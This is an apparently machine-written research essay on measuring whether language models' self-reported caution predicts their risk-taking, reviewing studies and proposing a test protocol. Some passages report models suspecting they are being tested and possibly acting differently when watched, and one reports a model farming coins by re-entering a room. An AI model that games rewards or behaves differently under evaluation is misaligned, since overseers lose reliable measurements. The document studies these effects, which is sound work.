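Giving a questionnaire to Buchanan and Foster's two versions of Llama would show whether the answers match a known difference in behaviour, but not why. A model might call itself careful and turn few cards because it has learned how careful people answer and play. Another might call itself careful and turn many because losing make-believe points has no consequences for it. The match in the first case and the mismatch in the second would both be weak evidence of how cautious the models are.

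### Points that buy nothing

Smith's theory of induced value only works if players want more of the reward. Someone who doesn't care about points risks nothing they value by turning over 30 cards, so a high count wouldn't be a sign of boldness.

Promising a model money doesn't seem to improve its work. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. The models got 68.6% of the answers right when offered $0.50 for each correct one, and 68.1% when told there was no payment. With 3,680 answers in each condition, an effect of more than about three percentage points would probably have shown up.

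Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. But many of these models can vary how long they reason before answering, so that conclusion is too strong. A simpler explanation is that the models were already trying to answer correctly, as the prompt instructed. They got every addition right, so a bonus couldn't have improved their scores on those, and most of them may have been unable to solve the sudokus whatever the bonus.

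Penalties and rewards can affect a model's choices more when it has to trade one off against the other. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, with the goal of maximising points. In a control version with no other consequences, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs, so they all understood the basic game. The researchers then told the models that picking 3 would also cause a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. As the rating rose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ switched from mostly picking 3 to mostly avoiding it. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was. When picking 2 brought pleasure instead, GPT-4o gave up a point if the pleasure was strong enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

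Keeling and colleagues suggest that some models represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate a choice, but they don't claim that the models felt anything. A model could use such a representation just to predict what a person would do. Some choices also didn't follow the intensity. When the scale used words instead of numbers, Command R+ went back to picking 3 at "excruciating", the worst level of pain.

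Consequences designed for an AI had less consistent effects. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with reduced computing power, shutdown, deletion and similar penalties, and pleasure with free time. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and at most five showed a coherent one. The wording may partly explain this, because it is unclear what deletion at level 4 out of 10 would mean.

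Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared stated preferences with behaviour more directly. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, once the model had read four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, entering the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. The table shows the average number of letters read per session, with favourite topics before the slash and criticism after it.

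| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 most often chose letters about topics they had said they liked. But when criticism paid best, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 read more criticism than any other kind of letter. Sonnet 3.7 kept walking in and out of the criticism room after it had stopped reading, and collected about 1,150 coins per session. The table may understate the coins' effect, because its totals include the four letters read before the coins appeared. However, each condition had only ten sessions.

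The models could not buy anything with the coins, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. The models may have treated collecting coins as the goal, as players do in many games. This would also explain why money made no difference in the effort tasks, where the goal was already clear. Rewards in a prompt may work mainly as a hint about the task's goal. If so, a model that turns many cards may just be treating a high score as the goal.

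Researchers can check whether a model weighs a reward at all by changing its price. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models voted on a tax to pay for watershed improvements, on behalf of a person with a given income. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the person earned $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at that price, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. No price changed Haiku's votes, so they can't measure how much it values the improvements, even if they look like strong support for the environment.

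### Familiar games with published results

A model trained on psychology and economics papers about the card task, the ultimatum game and the Iowa Gambling Task might recognise a game and repeat what people usually do in it. If it also recognised the questionnaire, its answers could match its choices in the game as the research would predict.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B readily copy preferences they read about. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then favoured Tenits themselves, though less so when this cost them more. They still favoured Tenits when the examples showed nothing about people's tastes, such as a preference for 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. (The prompt did say that people treat the currencies differently,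 so the models had some reason to infer a preference.)

In another experiment, the models read one of three research summaries on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The summaries gave losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times the weight of gains. The stronger the effect in the summary, the more loss-averse the models were in their own bets. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers on human biases could become self-fulfilling. But they had told the models to answer "using only the information provided below", so copying the summary was close to following an instruction. The experiment also tested only research in the prompt, and models may use research from their training differently.

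Disguised tests give better evidence of whether a model's score reflects having seen the test in training. Li and colleagues changed the wording and payoffs of the Iowa task, and all five of their models still outscored people, so memory of the published version can't fully explain those scores. But when Song and colleagues disguised questionnaire items, about half of the apparent consistency disappeared. Familiarity may therefore distort results on questionnaires more than on games in which a model can work out a good answer.

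A well-known story can also give a trait word an unexpected meaning. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, the researchers told each model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" before a prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-235B cooperated with its partner more often when told it was selfish, by 91 percentage points with tiny penalties and 68 points with larger ones. Grok 4.20 showed a smaller reversal. The apparent mismatch between trait and behaviour may come from the game's setting, a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" prisoner may be one who helps the police and betrays the other prisoner. The researchers didn't establish the cause, and this explanation doesn't account for why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed the reversal only with tiny penalties. Retelling the game as two shops setting their prices would be a good test.

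Rewording alone does little to disguise a task. In their 2026 lottery study, Mikaelson and colleagues tried 37 rewordings, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50% chance", but a coin-flip gamble is easy to recognise in any of them. A better disguise changes the numbers as well as the story, so that a remembered answer would be wrong. In a warehouse version of the card task, for example, a worker can open up to 20 crates, of which 19 earn 12 points each and one loses 100 points and ends the shift. The risk-neutral choice is to open 11 crates. A model that moves towards 11 here, and towards the risk-neutral number in versions with different crates or payoffs, is responding to the payoffs, even if it remembers card games.

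### Tests that look like tests

People often describe themselves more favourably when they know that someone is judging them. *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar bias in GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that time. The models gave more flattering answers when they were shown more of the questionnaire at once. This bias could produce a mismatch if a model recognises the questionnaire as a test of character but treats the card game as arithmetic.

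Results from 2026 suggest that flattery is only part of the explanation in newer models. Nearly all the models Yang and colleagues tested described themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic than they acted, which is consistent with flattery. But most also described themselves as less open than they acted, even though most people consider openness a good quality.

Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. When Tagliabue and Dung tried out a wellbeing questionnaire, most of the commercial models refused to answer, in some cases every time. Tagliabue and Dung attribute this to training that discourages models from claiming feelings. They also point out that if a model has been rewarded for denying feelings, or for claiming to suffer, its statement is no evidence of what it feels. Likewise, if training rewards a model for sounding careful, its claim to have self-control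 is no evidence that it does.

A model could also act differently because it suspects it is being tested. In pilot sessions, Claude Opus 4 often suggested that the rooms were a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics. It stopped suggesting this in the main experiment, and Tagliabue and Dung suspect that the tone of the critical letters caused the change. The model may still have thought it was being tested without saying so.

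There is little direct evidence on whether current models take different risks when they think someone is watching. One of the 31 sentences that Mikaelson and colleagues added to their lottery told the model that a financial adviser would review its answer. With the 20% of sentences that gave the most unusual results excluded, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 didn't change, while Claude Opus 5's varied by about 0.9 tokens. But every version told the model that it was playing a choice game, so no version hid the test.

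A researcher could check for test awareness by putting the same decision into ordinary work, such as deciding how many shipments to send before an inspection, and comparing the choices with those in an obvious game. They could check for flattering self-descriptions by having the model choose between two equally attractive words on the questionnaire, such as "careful" and "decisive", since choosing "careful" over "reckless" reveals very little.

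### Many runs of one model are not many people

Yechiam and Tarabeih treated each session with a model as a separate participant and ran 100 sessions per condition for each model. That is reasonable for testing whether a text changes the choices of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, but it wouldn't support conclusions about language models in general, because all the sessions come from those two models.

How much extra runs help depends on how similar they are. If two runs of the same model correlate at ρ, then *n* models with *k* runs each provide about as much information about differences between models as

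*nk*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 12 models with 27 runs each and ρ = 0.9, this is 324/24.4, or about 13. The 324 runs are worth hardly more than one run per model.

A correlation across people measures whether those who call themselves cautious take fewer risks than others, but a correlation across the seeds and temperatures of one model measures whether it takes fewer risks in the runs where it calls itself more cautious. A model with a perfectly steady attitude to risk would show no such correlation, even if it described itself accurately, because neither its self-description nor its choices would vary. Gemini 3.8 Flash's choices were nearly this steady in Mikaelson and colleagues' lotteries, where its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.002 tokens.

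Averaging each model's runs and then comparing the averages across models avoids this problem. Kocielnik and colleagues say that differences between models' self-reports correlate with differences in their behaviour and could help people choose a model. But they had only 11 models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.60 to be significant.

Noise weakens correlations in either design. The standard formula is

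observed *r* ≈ true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

In Kocielnik and colleagues' card task, the consistency of self-reports was 0.23 and the consistency of behaviour was 0.41. If these were reliabilities, even a perfect link would produce an observed correlation of only √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.12 could then reflect a true correlation of about 0.12/0.31, or 0.39. That would not be weak by human standards, since an observed correlation of 0.1 in people corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.26, given Bagaïni and colleagues' reliabilities of 0.61 for risk questionnaires and 0.25 for risk tasks.

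The estimate of 0.39 is very uncertain. If the margin of error on 0.12 is about 0.08 either way, as it was for the same task in a shared conversation, the true link could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.65. The two consistency figures are also only proxies for reliability, because they compare shared conversations with separate ones. In the shared conversations, the models had just answered questions about strategy, which changed how some of them played. If that effect explains part of the inconsistency in behaviour, the true reliability is higher than 0.41, which makes the true link weaker than 0.39.

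Repeating each measure under identical conditions would help to settle this. If the errors are independent, the average of *k* repeats has a reliability of

*k* × *r*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the reliability of a single measurement. Ten repeats would raise 0.23 to about 0.75 and 0.41 to about 0.87. A true link of 0.39 would then appear as a correlation of about 0.32, while a true link of zero would stay near zero.

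### Predictions borrowed from people

In Han and colleagues' study, the links between traits and behaviour ran in the same direction as in people from 45% of the time for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait could be distinguished from the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models don't follow the human pattern, but they could still have a pattern of their own.

If a model always turned more cards in the runs where it rated its self-regulation higher, it would fail on this link because people show the opposite pattern. A company that knew the direction could still use the rating to predict the model's behaviour, just as well as if the link ran the same way as in people. A link is useless for prediction if its direction keeps changing, which researchers can check by estimating the direction from half of the boards and testing it on the other half.

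Predictions can also come from theory. *Validity Without Ground Truth* relies on principles such as these: support for a tax should fall as the tax rises, and an improvement should be worth at least as much as any smaller improvement it contains. Such tests can show whether a model's choices are consistent with each other without assuming that the model resembles a person, but they rest on other assumptions. For example, multiplying every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number should leave a player's choices unchanged only if the player cares solely about the penalties. The models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* also had a crime story and a character to take into account.

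### How to test whether a model is cautious

Because "this model is cautious" is a claim about one model, testing it requires a definition of "cautious" rather than a correlation. One possible definition is that a cautious model accepts a lower average score in return for a lower chance of a loss.

The researcher first explains the card game and asks the model to rate statements about the trade-off between average score and risk of loss, such as "I would accept a lower average score to make a loss less likely". The researcher reverses half of the statements to reveal any general preference for high or low ratings. The model plays the game in separate conversations so that its ratings can't prime its choices, and the researcher repeats both measures many times.

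The best number of cards to turn should vary between boards and usually be near the middle of the range. With one loss card, gains of 20 points and a loss of 250, turning 19 cards earns the most, about 113 points on average, but hits the loss card 59% of the time. Turning 10 cards earns about 88 points on average and hits it 31% of the time. A model that understands this and still chooses 10 is cautious by the definition above. The prompt should make clear that a loss card doesn't cancel earlier gains. It should also say what the points are for, such as a cent each for the user, without saying how to play. In half of the conversations, the researcher should ask how many cards to leave face down instead of how many to turn. A model that would turn 10 should then answer 22, whereas one biased toward low numbers will give a low number both times.

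For the calculation check, the researcher asks the model to work out the average score for a few choices. In another version, the prompt lists the averages and the chances of a loss. The disguised versions use new stories and numbers, and at least one looks like ordinary work. The researcher can then fit a formula to the choices in some stories and test how well it predicts the choices in the others, as Dong and colleagues did with versions that had equivalent payoffs. The second task could be the balloon game with the odds of a burst stated in advance.

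Before collecting any data, the researcher writes down how far below the best number of cards to flip counts as cautious, and which results would justify excluding a model. This prevents decisions like dropping Grok 4 from a comparison after its results didn't fit the pattern.

| Result for a model that calls itself cautious | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| It stops below the best number on most boards, in all the stories and in the balloon game, and passes the calculation check | It is cautious in games of this kind, and its self-description is accurate for them |
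| It does this with cards but not with balloons | It is cautious in the card game, but perhaps not in general |
| It chooses close to the best number everywhere | It maximises the average score, and its self-description is wrong for these games |
| It gives about the same number on every board | It follows a rule of thumb or prefers certain numbers |
| It stops early only when it has to calculate the averages itself | Poor arithmetic made it look cautious |
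| It is cautious in the familiar card game but not in the disguised versions | Familiarity or the story explains its play better than a general attitude to risk |
| It is cautious in obvious games but not in ordinary work | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |

To test whether self-descriptions predict caution in language models generally, a researcher needs many models, each with one averaged rating and one averaged behaviour score. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.47, the usual figure for people's intentions and actions, requires about 33 models. A correlation of 0.30 requires about 85, and 0.20 requires about 194. The numbers needed are probably higher, because models from the same company tend to resemble one another.

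If ratings and choices correlated across models but not within them, a questionnaire could help a buyer choose between models, but not predict how one model's play would change with its settings. If both measures were reliable and varied between models but did not correlate across them, that would be strong evidence that self-descriptions are poor predictors of caution in these games. The same result from unreliable measures would be inconclusive.
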